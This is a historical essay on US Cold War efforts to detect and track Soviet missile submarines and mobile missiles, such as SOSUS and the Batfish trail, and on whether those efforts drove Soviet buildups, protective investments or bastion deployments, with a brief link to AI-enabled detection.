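# Cold War precedents for hunting submarines and mobile missiles

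## The 2015 claim that hidden nuclear forces could be found

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to protect some of their nuclear weapons from a surprise attack by the other. Both put missiles in hardened underground silos and sent nuclear-powered submarines to sea with long-range ballistic missiles. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union also began to move intercontinental missiles around on trucks and trains. The United States spent heavily on finding these submarines and mobile missiles. How well it succeeded, and whether the Soviet Union built more weapons as a result, bears on what nuclear states may do if artificial intelligence makes hidden forces easier to find.

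### Second strike and counterforce

A second strike is retaliation with the nuclear weapons that survive an enemy's first attack. It is secure if enough weapons are sure to survive to do damage the attacker would find unacceptable, though strategists disagree about how much damage that is. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons, rather than its cities, to prevent or limit retaliation. Many theorists hold that once two rivals both have a secure second strike, neither can win a nuclear war, extra weapons give almost no advantage, and the arms race should die down.

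In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) warned that such security was hard to achieve. He worked at the RAND Corporation, the research organisation where much early American thinking about nuclear war took place. He distinguished a capability to "strike first" from a capability to "strike second". A force that can strike second must do six things: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through its defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even if the ten bombers were kept at ten separate places in extremely strong shelters, the chance of any one surviving was about one in a million.

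That calculation holds only if the attacker knows where the bombers are. Without that knowledge, even an attacker with a huge arsenal can't target them. This is why submarines and mobile missiles (land-based missiles that move by road or rail) came to look like the way to protect nuclear weapons from attack. A satellite photograph of a missile truck, for example, is out of date once the truck moves.

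By the 1980s most specialists thought mobility would keep nuclear forces from being found and destroyed. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, quotes many who held this view. Henry Kissinger predicted in 1955 that the submarine would bring a stalemate even if one side had far more weapons and better technology. In 1983 the physicist Richard Garwin found it "inconceivable" that a navy could for long follow every submarine in a fleet covertly, continuously and closely enough to attack. Karl Lautenschläger, writing in 1986, saw no foreseeable threat to missile submarines from anti-submarine technology. On land, Michael Brower argued in 1989 that mobile missiles would scatter over road and rail networks and rarely use their radios, and Charles Glaser expected the new Soviet mobile missiles to make up for the growing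 vulnerability of Soviet silos. Later writers applied the same view to China, Iran and North Korea. James Acton called the search for well-hidden mobile missiles "fiendishly difficult", Jan Lodal and Michael Gerson made similar points, and the Chinese analyst Li Bin doubted that American radar satellites could follow China's launchers.

### The thesis and its precedent

Long and Green think this consensus is badly overstated. They mainly argue that American intelligence for counterforce was "far better than most knowledgeable experts have believed". They say the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines with seabed microphones and attack submarines that trailed them, and had at least some success against mobile missiles by intercepting their communications. They add that sensors have improved greatly since 1991, so analysts who treat mobile missiles as untargetable today are relying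 on old evidence. Li Bin's study, for instance, covers radar satellites but leaves out intercepted signals, ground sensors and stealthy drones.

"Stalking the Secure Second Strike" opens with an earlier case in which experts were wrong. In the 1950s most RAND strategists believed that the United States could not attack Soviet nuclear forces because it did not know where the Soviet air bases were. Wohlstetter shared the worry, and wrote in 1958 that a totalitarian country could keep its forces secret "very much better than a Western democracy". According to the historian Andrew David May, when a colleague proposed counterforce, a "chorus of protest" shouted the idea down.

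Two RAND analysts, Joseph Loftus and Andrew Marshall, had security clearances that most of their colleagues lacked, and they knew that Soviet bomber bases were not as secret or well protected as those colleagues imagined. Through a programme called Wringer, the Air Force interviewed more than 300,000 former prisoners of war in the American zone of Germany between 1947 and 1956, according to *The WRINGER Collection*, an archived web page on the surviving reports. A similar programme ran in Japan. The Soviet Union had used these men as forced labour to rebuild the country after the war, and almost all of them, from skilled technicians to ordinary labourers, could describe at least roughly where they had worked. Planners combined the interviews with German wartime photographs, pictures that aircraft took at a slant from outside the Soviet border, and secret flights over Soviet territory, including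 those of the U-2 spy plane. From the summer of 1960 the Corona satellites photographed the whole country. Marshall complained that year that RAND had looked like "babes in the woods" in front of Air Force audiences who knew better. He wrote that the Soviet bombers were "sitting ducks", with no aircraft on ground alert and six to eight hours needed just to load them.

The episode is good evidence that outside experts can be badly wrong about what intelligence agencies know, but weaker evidence about submarines and trucks. An air base does not move, so a labourer's memory of it could still be useful years later, and one good photograph could establish its position. A mobile missile's position may be useful for only an hour. Long and Green therefore need separate evidence for moving targets, which takes up most of their article.

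### What the article leaves open

Finding a weapon is only one part of destroying it. Long and Green explicitly take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular date. They point out that Soviet forces became much harder to disarm during the 1960s for reasons that had little to do with hiding: the Soviet Union built more missile launchers, fitted them with multiple warheads, hardened its silos, and cut its launch time from several hours to minutes in a crisis.

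They also do not test whether the American hunt caused any Soviet buildup. They describe some Soviet reactions, mainly at sea, but their subject is American capability. They leave open whether civilian leaders in Washington understood and approved of the effort, or whether it grew out of the interests of the services and agencies that ran it.

The 2015 paper predicts that if China behaves like earlier rising powers, it will not accept decisive nuclear inferiority forever, and that an arms race with the United States could follow, which would be expensive and increase political hostility. For a weaker state such as Iran, it suggests the opposite could happen, because the prospect of having to build a force that American sensors cannot find might persuade Tehran to give up. Both predictions rest on general reasoning about how states behave. The Soviet case might have supported the first, but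 only if someone had shown that being hunted made Moscow build more.

The article won the Amos Perlmutter Prize of the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, and Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, thought it deserved to. He called its account of the intelligence programmes carefully researched and well documented. He predicted that the experts it criticises would object to the frequent use of words such as "surely", "likely" and "could have" in the passages on what the intelligence achieved. He also worried that better intelligence would add to the temptation to strike first in a crisis, and that while some adversaries might give up, major powers "will feel compelled to run the nuclear race". Ross overstates the article's thesis, however. He reads it as saying that intelligence is no longer an obstacle to a first strike, but it claims only that intelligence was a smaller obstacle than people thought.

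Some of the scepticism has since softened. *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) is a debate about a later book by Green on the nuclear competition of the 1970s. In that debate, Glaser, one of the experts whom the 2015 article disputes, accepted that Soviet missile submarines had been more vulnerable for much of the Cold War than the unclassified literature had indicated. But he thought the Soviet Union had probably kept its capacity for "assured destruction", the ability to devastate the United States in retaliation, because its submarines were most exposed when its silos were still very hard to destroy. Green agrees that the stalemate lasted, but argues that pressure on the Soviet force was still useful, since a rival who fears for its future second strike grows more cautious and diverts money into protecting it. Glaser thinks creating such doubts brings little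 benefit unless the attacker can really limit the damage it would suffer.

In the same exchange, Green wrote that China's current push for a larger and more survivable arsenal was just what his theory would predict. He added that the theory would be false for China if Beijing stopped well short of assured destruction. That condition makes the forecast easier to check than it was in 2015, though a large Chinese arsenal would not show that American sensors were the reason for it.

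### How much is still secret

Ross's list of hedging words is a fair guide to where documentary evidence is missing. Most of what signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) contributed to tracking Soviet submarines remains classified, as Long and Green acknowledge. So does much of the work of Washington's task force on finding mobile missiles. A declassified history of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, has two pages on the agency's part in that effort, but censors blacked out both pages completely. Green told Talmadge and colleagues that he had never seen a document that discussed the government's analysis of anti-submarine warfare in any detail. One of the boldest claims in his book, that the United States could have destroyed the entire deployed Soviet submarine fleet on a signal in the 1970s, comes from an unnamed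 former intelligence official.

Much of the open evidence therefore comes from people who took part in the hunt and had reason to be proud of it. That doesn't justify dismissing them, and reasoning from public facts alone has a poor record too. Wohlstetter recalled that the Nobel laureate P. M. S. Blackett, in a 1956 book, judged it fairly safe to assume that no military secret would upset his analysis, and a few pages later wrongly thought it unlikely that a hydrogen bomb would fit on an intercontinental missile. The case that submarines could be found is still stronger than the case for mobile missiles, because more of the participants have talked about it and the methods are better known. For mobile missiles, Long and Green often have to infer what the United States achieved from what it was trying to do.

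### Kinds of response and tests of cause

Mahnken, in *Book Review Roundtable*, cautions against carrying the phrase "arms race" over from the Cold War without checking how far it fitted the Cold War itself. People often use the phrase for any reaction to a nuclear threat, but a threatened state can respond in three different ways. A numerical buildup adds launchers or warheads. Protective investment makes existing forces harder to destroy, for example by quieting submarines, hardening silos, making missiles mobile or giving them escorts. A posture change alters how the forces operate, such as keeping them on higher alert or launching them on warning of an attack. The Soviet changes of the 1960s included all three.

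Some simple arithmetic shows why a state might prefer one to another. Suppose it has N launchers, the attacker can locate each of them with probability L, and a launcher that the attacker has located dies with probability K. On average, the number that survive is

N × (1 − L × K).

If a state has 100 launchers, with L at 0.5 and K at 0.9 (the figures are invented), 55 survive. The owner can raise that to about 82 by building 50 more launchers or by making the existing 100 harder to find, so that L falls to 0.2. It can also launch on warning, before the attack lands. The formula then no longer applies, but the owner has to act on a warning that may be false. A threat to hidden forces can thus produce a strong reaction even if no warheads are added. Which reaction a state chooses will depend on what each costs and what treaties allow.

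Attributing any of these responses to the hunt requires first establishing whether the threat came before the decision to respond. Deployment dates can be misleading because submarines and missiles take years to design and build. A state may also act on a threat it expects. Glaser notes that by the early 1970s people already expected Soviet silos to be highly vulnerable by the mid-to-late 1980s.

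For a tracking method to explain anything Moscow built, Moscow must also have known about it, or at least believed in it. This is a difficulty with intelligence programmes, because their owners usually hide them. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* explains that a state that reveals a secret capability may gain political advantage but risks losing the capability's value in war. Soviet leaders also had other grounds for fearing a first strike. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former officials told interviewers that American missile deployments had convinced the high command that the missile fields were first-strike weapons. A Soviet decision to protect its forces could have been a response to those missiles alone.

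Rival explanations may fit better even when the timing and the knowledge are right. One is bureaucracy. Green argues that American leaders chose to compete and were not forced into it by the military. Scott Sagan, in the roundtable that Mahnken introduces, replies that military planners had more influence than this allows. He says they defined "city" so narrowly that strikes ordered to spare Soviet cities would have destroyed them anyway, and that civilian officials discovered this only in the 1980s. Green thinks civilian control was much weaker in the Soviet Union, so the objection has more force there. Another explanation is parity, the wish to match a rival's numbers whatever its sensors can do. Treaty limits also matter. Green argues that Washington used arms control to cap numbers, where it expected Moscow to do well, and kept the competition in technology open. Under such a cap, a state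 may improve its weapons because it is not allowed to add more.

The same tests can be applied to a better-documented case, the American buildup of the late 1970s and early 1980s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes it as largely a reaction to the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s, so the order of events fits, and Washington certainly knew about the programme. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring the means to destroy most American missiles in a first strike. Soviet documents that Podvig examined show that it had no such capability and strongly suggest that it never sought one; American intelligence had overestimated both the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the hardness of Soviet silos. Because a mistaken belief helped start the American buildup, Moscow's beliefs about what the United States could do matter more than actual American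 capabilities in explaining the Soviet response to the American hunt. Green expects no full answer about Soviet thinking until Russia opens more of its archives.

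## Tracking Soviet missile submarines and the Soviet retreat to home waters

Until the early 1970s, Soviet missile submarines were noisy, and they had to cross much of an ocean before their missiles could reach most of the United States. In *The Third Battle*, a history of American anti-submarine warfare, Cote (2000) calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the US Navy's "happy time". By the 1980s, most Soviet missile submarines that went to sea stayed close to home, and Western intelligence believed that the Soviet Navy's first wartime task was to protect them.

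### From a distant sound to a trailed submarine

Sound travels faster in warm water and under high pressure, so it slows down with depth as the water gets colder, then speeds up again further down as the pressure increases. Sound bends towards the layer where it travels slowest, called the deep sound channel. Noise in that layer therefore curves back whenever it starts to leave, and it can travel hundreds of miles with little loss.

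SOSUS, the American network of seabed microphones, picked up sound in this channel. Engineers laid the first test array off the Bahamas in 1951, and by 1958 the network covered both coasts of the United States and Hawaii. The original arrays had 40 microphones along 1,000 feet of cable. They had to be long because low-frequency sound, which travels furthest, has long wavelengths, and a short array cannot determine its direction. The cables carried the signals to processing stations on shore.

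At long range a submarine is much quieter than the sea around it, but its pumps, gears and propeller blades turn at steady rates, and each produces a steady tone at its own frequency. The stations split the incoming sound into narrow frequency bands and averaged each band over time. A machine's tone raised the average in its band above the background noise, so it could be detected even when the sea drowned out the submarine as a whole. Early experiments that listened for the broad rushing noise of ships' propellers had reached about 100 miles, but with narrow bands the same arrays could sometimes detect tones across an entire ocean basin. In 1961, as Cote recounts, SOSUS followed the American missile submarine George Washington across the Atlantic to Britain. In July 1962 an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine as it passed between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.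 Early nuclear submarines were easier to detect this way because their reactor pumps ran constantly, while a diesel submarine goes quiet when it runs on its battery.

SOSUS gave the Navy an area to search, sometimes a very large one, rather than an exact position. Many contacts turned out to be merchant ships or sea animals. Soviet submarines from the northern bases had to pass through the Greenland-Iceland-UK gap to reach the open Atlantic, which narrowed the search, and the Navy decided in 1965 to put arrays there. An attack submarine could then wait near the gap until SOSUS directed it to an approaching boat.

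After finding its target, the attack submarine moved in behind it, where the target's sonar detected sounds poorly. Earlier American boats could do this only with difficulty. The Sturgeon class, which entered service in 1967, was quieter and had a large spherical sonar that covered a wider angle, so a crew could follow closely without being detected. If the crew lost contact, patrol aircraft dropped floating microphones that radioed back the sounds they picked up. The aircraft could often find the target again and direct the submarine back to it.

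### The trail of March 1978

The Sturgeon-class submarine USS Batfish needed every part of this chain in 1978. Norman Polmar and Kenneth Moore describe the operation in an account republished by the Submarine Force Museum. American spy satellites and CIA-sponsored Norwegian intelligence work had indicated that a Yankee, the main Soviet missile submarine of the time, would probably leave its base on the Kola Peninsula. Batfish sailed from Virginia to meet it, towing a 1,100-foot sonar array. A SOSUS array based in Norway picked up the Yankee as it rounded the North Cape, and Batfish made contact in the Norwegian Sea on 17 March. Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* places the contact about 200 miles above the Arctic Circle.

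Batfish followed the Yankee for 51 hours and 350 nautical miles, then lost it in a severe storm on 19 March. A P-3 patrol aircraft flew out from Iceland to search. The Americans had intermittent contact the next day and regained firm contact late on 21 March, between Iceland and the Faroe Islands. Batfish then trailed the Yankee continuously for 44 days. The Yankee covered 8,870 nautical miles in that time, averaging only about eight knots, and spent 19 days on alert, much of it some 1,600 nautical miles from the American coast. Batfish stopped trailing the Yankee when it returned to the Norwegian Sea.

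This was probably not the longest trail of a Yankee up to then, although the museum's text says it was. HistoryCentral's *Lapon II SSN-661* and *Whitey Mack* (2010), from Don Moore's War Tales, both report that USS Lapon followed a Yankee for 47 days in 1969.

The Yankee's habits made it easier to trail. It often used its active sonar, which sends out pulses that anyone nearby can hear. It came to periscope depth twice a day and turned to check behind itself on a rigid schedule. Thomas Evans, who commanded Batfish, said of Soviet crews in a war, "You bet they would change their tactics and procedures." The Navy released a censored report of the trail in 2000 for an exhibition at the Smithsonian, along with one about a cruise missile submarine in the Pacific. The Navy chose to publish these two successes, so they don't show what share of Soviet patrols it followed. According to the same Submarine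 Force Museum text, some missile submarines reached the open ocean undetected. In October 1986 USS Augusta, while trailing a Soviet attack submarine, reportedly collided with a missile submarine that it had not noticed.

### The Delta class and the bastions

From 1973 the Soviet Navy deployed the Delta class, an enlarged Yankee whose missiles could fly roughly 3,500 to 4,500 miles. The navy eventually built 42 of them in four versions. A Delta could hit the United States from the Barents Sea north of Norway, from the Sea of Okhotsk on the Pacific side, or from under the Arctic ice. It no longer had to pass the SOSUS barriers, and Soviet ships and aircraft could protect it. Western analysts called these protected waters bastions.

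Many of these waters are too shallow for a deep sound channel, so even a fairly loud Delta was inaudible at very long range. Under the ice, according to the Submarine Force Museum text, the noise of moving ice and sea life interferes with listening, radio hardly works, and homing torpedoes may go off course. Aircraft and surface ships are of little use there. But the hunters still had some advantages. Cote says that the floor of the Barents Sea is smooth and reflects sound well, and that submariners who served there often praised the sonar conditions. Because the missile submarines left from known ports, a waiting attack submarine also had a place to start its search, as it had earlier at the Greenland-Iceland-UK gap.

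In 1988 the US Director of Naval Intelligence estimated that the force guarding Soviet missile submarines included virtually all the available surface warships and combat aircraft of the Northern and Pacific fleets and about 75 per cent of available attack submarines (quoted in Breemer, *The Soviet Navy's SSBN Bastions*, 1989). Earlier directors had named particular vessels for the role, including the aircraft carrier Kiev, the battlecruiser Kirov and the then-new Victor III attack submarine.

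The Victor III, first deployed in 1978, was the first Soviet submarine whose quietness surprised the US Navy. American engineers had wrongly predicted quieter Soviet submarines so often since the early 1960s that, as one of them admitted about the Delta, "we lost a lot of credibility". The Akula class of the mid-1980s was quieter still, because Soviet yards had learned to isolate noisy machinery from the hull and used milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba to cut quieter propellers. An Akula could pass SOSUS undetected, and one participant whom Cote quotes said the "entire Navy had to deploy" to find one and stay in contact with it. Soviet missile submarines, which the Americans most wanted to find, remained louder than the best Soviet attack submarines and were therefore easier to hear than their escorts.

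### Did the hunt cause the retreat?

Moscow ordered the Delta's missile about five years before the US Navy followed a Yankee through a whole patrol, so the Delta could not have been a response to that trailing. The Federation of American Scientists' *R-29 / SS-N-8 SAWFLY* says that designers began preliminary work on the missile in 1963 and that the Soviet government approved its development on 28 September 1964. Missilery.info's *R-29 submarine ballistic missile (RSM-40)* gives the same approval date. The Yankees did not begin to deploy until 1968. HistoryCentral reports that in 1969 Lapon took part in an exercise to show senior admirals that trailing another submarine was feasible, and its 47-day trail of a Yankee came later that year.

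An expected threat could still have played a part. American officials told Congress in 1963 and 1964 that they intended to attack Soviet missile submarines in wartime. According to Missilery.info, the missile's range removed the need to patrol inside an enemy's anti-submarine defences, but that effect is not evidence of why anyone ordered the missile in 1964. A longer range was attractive even without such a threat, because a boat that can fire from near its port spends less time in transit.

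There is a better case that the hunt led the Soviet fleet to start guarding its missile submarines. The fleet practised cutting Western sea lanes in a worldwide exercise in 1975, but in later exercises it concentrated on finding enemy submarines and protecting its own missile boats. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, had been selling Moscow secrets since the late 1960s, including information on submarine operations, war plans and SOSUS. Cote writes that the change in Soviet behaviour puzzled American naval intelligence until the Navy broke Walker's ring and learned that his information had shown Moscow how vulnerable its missile submarines were. Soviet crews also had more direct evidence from collisions with the American submarines trailing them, and *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* counts at least three in 1970 alone.

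The Soviet Union could have learned much of this from public sources. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse 1986), a Center for Naval Analyses study for the US Navy, reviews congressional hearings and official reports from 1970 to 1985. In 1976 an admiral testified that in war the Navy could not tell Soviet attack submarines from missile submarines. A year later another said that in a conventional war all enemy submarines would be "fair game". The Carter administration's arms control statement for the 1980 budget year denied that it was developing a capability against missile submarines, but later editions weakened the denial, and the edition for 1983 omitted it. Perse concludes that Moscow had good reason to expect attacks on its missile submarines long before the Navy said so openly in 1986. He shows what Soviet analysts could have read but has to infer how they interpreted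 it.

Breemer, who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, had a more basic objection. The Soviet Union had never acknowledged a bastion strategy, he wrote, and the idea was "strictly a Western construct". Specialists who read the same Soviet articles and had access to much the same intelligence could not agree on the motive:

- James McConnell thought that the Communist Party had decided in 1971 to hold the submarines back as a bargaining tool during a nuclear war. Michael MccGwire traced the decision to 1966 and saw the submarines as insurance in case American technology somehow neutralised the land-based missiles.
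- Others blamed technical weaknesses, such as noisy boats, slow overhauls and a shortage of trained crews.
- Kenneth McGruther suspected the Soviet Navy of looking after itself. It had won money for a large fleet by promising to hunt American missile submarines, found that it couldn't, and needed a new reason for the ships.

Breemer doubted that vulnerability to tracking explained the Soviet patrol routine. If Moscow feared a sudden attack, he argued, keeping most of the boats tied up in a few crowded ports was the worst possible solution. The routine also had not changed with the Typhoon class, which a NATO admiral called the quietest submarine yet built. Breemer's point about ports is weaker if Moscow expected a war to begin with weeks of conventional fighting, because the boats could then put to sea before anyone used nuclear weapons. The Typhoon's patrol routine is harder to explain by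 noise alone, though even a quiet boat had little reason to leave protected waters if it carried long-range missiles.

Cote takes the Soviet fear of American submarines seriously but concedes that documents on the sources of Soviet behaviour are lacking. On the present evidence, the hunt for Soviet missile submarines probably helped turn the Soviet fleet into a guard force, but probably did not produce the missile that made the bastions possible.

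### The American reply

The Delta forced Washington to decide whether to go after missile submarines in their own waters. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the Navy in the early 1970s, preferred to leave them alone and protect the Atlantic routes to Europe, but those who wanted to go after them prevailed. In a crisis or at the start of a war, American attack submarines would surge into the bastions and spend the 30 to 60 days of conventional fighting sinking the submarines they found. This would shift the nuclear balance in America's favour and keep the best Soviet attack submarines at home as guards when they might otherwise sink Western ships. Most of the plan existed by the late 1970s. Admiral James Watkins, then head of the Navy, published it in January 1986 as part of the Maritime Strategy.

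The mission helped to justify a goal of 100 attack submarines. It also shaped a new class, Seawolf, which could search at higher speed without its own noise drowning out other sounds and carried many more torpedoes because it would fight far from port. The Navy added ships to tow long listening arrays near the bastions and acquired microphones that it could lay there at short notice. American intelligence also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the floor of the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, and learned about the timing and tactics of patrols. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* infers that the taps "surely" helped the tracking.

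The Navy concealed some of these capabilities and deliberately revealed others. Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the rival may be unable to counter it, and the Navy's behavior fits this argument fairly well. For years, American forces avoided active sonar when they followed up SOSUS contacts, so that the Soviets would not learn how well the network worked. With the details, the Soviet navy could build quieter submarines, as it eventually did. But on at least three occasions in the 1980s, the whole American attack submarine force put to sea within days, partly to impress Moscow. Soviet planners could see from this that the Americans might reach the Barents Sea first, but not how to hide from them.

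Accounts differ on whether the plan would have worked. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Navy could identify Soviet submarines individually and had attack submarines trailing those at sea. He felt able to "do something quite serious to the Soviet SSBN force on very short notice". But Watkins himself had once called the ice-covered Soviet coastal seas "a beautiful place to hide", and nearly all unclassified studies were pessimistic because shallow water and quieter boats would make searching slow.

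These judgements partly concern different situations. Jeremiah's confidence is believable for an ordinary day in peacetime, but much less so for the second week of a war. Cote puts the Soviet force at about 65 missile submarines, with 80 to 90 per cent in port in peacetime, which leaves roughly 7 to 13 at sea. The Americans had 100 attack submarines. With a fifth of them deployed forward, about 20 would have been available, enough to follow most of the Soviet boats at sea if other missions did not take too many. The Americans could also have waited outside the ports if they arrived before the rest of the Soviet fleet left. Otherwise, the same attack submarines would have had to search for more than 50 additional boats across the Barents, the Sea of Okhotsk and the Arctic.

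Success could also have been dangerous. The political scientist Barry Posen warned in the 1980s that conventional attacks on Soviet nuclear forces could set off a nuclear war that neither side intended, because Moscow might take the losses for the start of a disarming strike. In a critique introduced by FAS (1986), Tom Stefanick noted that the campaign might also threaten submarine bases. Brooks, an American ambassador who had commanded a submarine, later summarised the critics' case as "use or lose", meaning that a leader who expects to lose his missiles has a reason to fire them. Some critics wanted treaties to limit attack submarines or ban them from the bastions.

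Watkins, by contrast, expected each sinking to make nuclear escalation less attractive to Moscow. The disagreement depends on how much the submarines mattered to Soviet leaders while their land-based missiles were intact. Breemer observed that no conventional weapon could destroy the Soviet missile fields, so Moscow would have kept most of its nuclear force while it lost submarines, which should have eased the pressure to fire. But he also asked how Moscow would react to slowly losing the submarines if they were its insurance.

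### Better protection under a cap on numbers

Most of the Soviet responses were protective investments or posture changes:

| Response | Date | Kind | Link to the hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile for the Delta | Approved 1964 | Protective investment | Too early for trailing; perhaps an expected threat |
| Missile submarines kept near home | From 1973 | Posture change | Plausible, but the new missile also made it convenient |
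| Fleet assigned to guard them | Mid-to-late 1970s | Protective investment and posture change | Probable, given Walker and US statements |
| Quieter attack submarines | From 1978 | Protective investment | Plausible, but quiet boats are better for every mission |
| American plans to surge into the bastions | Late 1970s | Posture change | Direct answer to the Delta |
| American goal of 100 attack submarines, and Seawolf | 1980s | More and better hunters, not a nuclear buildup | Partly an answer to the bastions |

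The Soviet Union did put many more missiles to sea. Cote's figures imply that it built 34 Yankee submarines before the Deltas. But the Americans practised trailing on the Yankees, so trailing cannot explain why Moscow ordered them. After 1972, the agreement from the American-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) limited the Soviet Navy to 62 modern missile submarines, and the Naval Submarine League notes that it kept that many. The Soviets built 76 Yankees and Deltas in all, so new boats eventually had to replace old ones. SALT also limited launch tubes. Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, says this was one reason the Soviets cancelled a ballistic missile for attacking ships, since every tube that carried one would have been unavailable for missiles aimed at land targets.

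Moscow built up to the treaty limit and stayed there, so its submarine numbers after 1972 cannot show whether the hunt for its submarines would have led it to build more without a treaty.

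## Soviet mobile missiles and the American effort to find them

Most Soviet land-based missiles stood in silos that American satellites could photograph, so their survival depended on the silos being strong enough to withstand an attack. As American missiles grew more accurate, the Soviet Union put some of its own on trucks and trains, and the United States had to work out how to find them.

### From stronger silos to mobile launchers

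In the late 1960s Soviet officers, weapon designers and politicians argued so fiercely about the missile force that the dispute became known as the "small civil war". Podvig writes that one side wanted to keep the vulnerable missiles of the 1960s, which were useful mainly for striking first, while the other wanted missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate. Yuri Mozzhorin, head of the missile-building ministry's research institute, told the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that only a guaranteed retaliatory strike would deter aggression, according to Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the 1980s arms talks. Mozzhorin's side won, and from 1974 the Soviet Union put new missiles with several warheads each into stronger silos.

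Many Soviet silos remained vulnerable to blast. The most common types of the 1960s could withstand no more than 30 pounds per square inch (psi). In 1985 fewer than a third of silos met the highest Soviet standard, 1,500 psi, and about two-fifths could withstand no more than 150 psi. American intelligence had put that highest standard at 5,000 psi or more. Podvig estimates that about 300 of the 1,398 Soviet missiles would have survived an American first strike in 1979, and that the number then fell as the United States deployed better missiles.

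Soviet designers had been trying to build a mobile intercontinental missile since the 1960s. They began the Temp-2S in 1969, and Moscow planned to deploy about 260 by 1985, but the missile was unsatisfactory and Soviet negotiators gave it up in the second round of SALT. In 1977 work began on the road-mobile Topol, known in the West as the SS-25, which carried one warhead and entered service in 1985. Work on the SS-24, a rail-mobile missile with ten warheads, began in 1979, and the first trains entered service in 1987.

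Podvig took his figures from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. The warhead totals in the last row are his launcher numbers multiplied by the number of warheads each type carried.

| | 1984 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-mobile SS-25 | 0 | 149 | 288 |
| Rail-mobile SS-24 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Missiles in silos | 1,398 | 1,246 | 1,077 |
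| All intercontinental missiles | 1,398 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| Approximate warheads | 6,500 | 6,400 | 6,500 |

Mobile missiles therefore replaced older ones without adding to the total. Podvig thinks internal factors, and not necessarily treaties, limited the size of the force. This is convincing for warheads, because planners had decided during the "small civil war" to build up to between 6,200 and 6,500 and stay there. Treaties probably explain more of the launcher total, which stayed within one launcher of 1,398 every year from 1980 to 1990. Factory schedules alone would be unlikely to keep it that steady. Moscow seems to have kept to the SALT limits even though the Reagan administration refused to submit the second SALT treaty to the Senate.

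The large increase in warheads had come earlier. In 1970 the Soviet Union had 1,254 intercontinental missiles, each carrying one warhead. The 1972 SALT agreement capped launchers but not the number of warheads per missile. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974. By the end of the decade, almost 500 Soviet missiles together carried more than 3,000 warheads. Podvig argues that Moscow mainly wanted more warheads available for retaliation. If so, the American threat did contribute to the increase, but it was a threat to silos whose positions Washington already knew, and the search for hidden weapons played no part.

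### What Soviet officials remembered

In the early 1990s John Hines, a former US government analyst, interviewed former Soviet officers, designers and party officials. Hines (1995) concluded in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* that Soviet nuclear force building had been "relatively unresponsive to U.S. actions". The people he interviewed blamed the defence industry, which delivered more weapons than the armed services requested. According to the National Security Archive, industry officials resisted cuts in missile production because workers would lose their jobs. When the industrial chief Dmitri Ustinov became defence minister, one general felt that the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy".

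Many of these witnesses were military men who had lost arguments to the industrialists, so their account is partly a grievance. Andrew Marshall, the former RAND analyst who sponsored the study for the Pentagon, was not entirely persuaded that industry had set the numbers. The interviews also contain evidence against the industrial explanation. Nearly all the witnesses said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike, and General Andrian Danilevich recalled that Moscow sought more intercontinental missiles because it thought Washington was trying to stay ahead.

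Cameron gives American counterforce a larger role, relying partly on Green and Long's *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), an article about Soviet reactions to the nuclear balance late in the Cold War. By the end of the 1970s, he writes, a new American warhead and the development of cruise missiles had made Soviet policymakers fear falling back into inferiority. They doubted that stronger silos would be enough and pushed harder for the SS-25. Milne (2017) likewise found in the archival study *Hope Springs Eternal* that neither government ever settled on the view that mutual vulnerability would last.

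These accounts are compatible if the American threat mainly influenced which kind of missile Moscow built, while industry and existing plans mainly determined how many. The threat also changed Soviet forces slowly. Soviet researchers had warned in the late 1960s that silos were vulnerable, but fixed missiles were still the core of the force in the early 1980s. Cameron attributes this delay to bureaucratic inertia and technical limits.

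Moscow could also save its missiles by launching them on warning. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin strongly opposed this, but by the end of the 1970s the Soviet Union had a network of warning radars. Satellites that could detect missile launches began limited operations in 1978, and an automated system could pass orders to the missile force quickly. Hines found that Soviet officers would have preferred to strike first in a nuclear war but doubted they could manage it, so they prepared extensively both to launch on warning and to retaliate after an attack. Launch on warning may help explain why Moscow tolerated so many weak silos, and why mobile missiles were still less than a quarter of the force in 1990. Mobile launchers gave Soviet leaders missiles to fire if the warning failed or they chose to wait.

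### Mobile missiles in the START talks

The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) began in 1982 and produced a treaty in 1991. Reagan administration officials argued that the counterforce threat from their accurate new submarine missile, the Trident II, would encourage Moscow to replace large silo missiles with small mobile ones. They said they welcomed this shift because they considered small mobile missiles more stable. In 1985, however, American negotiators proposed banning mobile missiles altogether, arguing that nobody could verify how many there were.

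Officials gave a further reason in internal papers, apparently from 1987, that Cameron quotes. They wrote that the United States had "no ability to effectively target" the Soviet mobile missiles and was unlikely to gain one soon. The proposed ban also conflicted with American plans for two mobile missiles. Moscow rejected it, and in March 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz said that Washington might permit mobile missiles if it could verify them.

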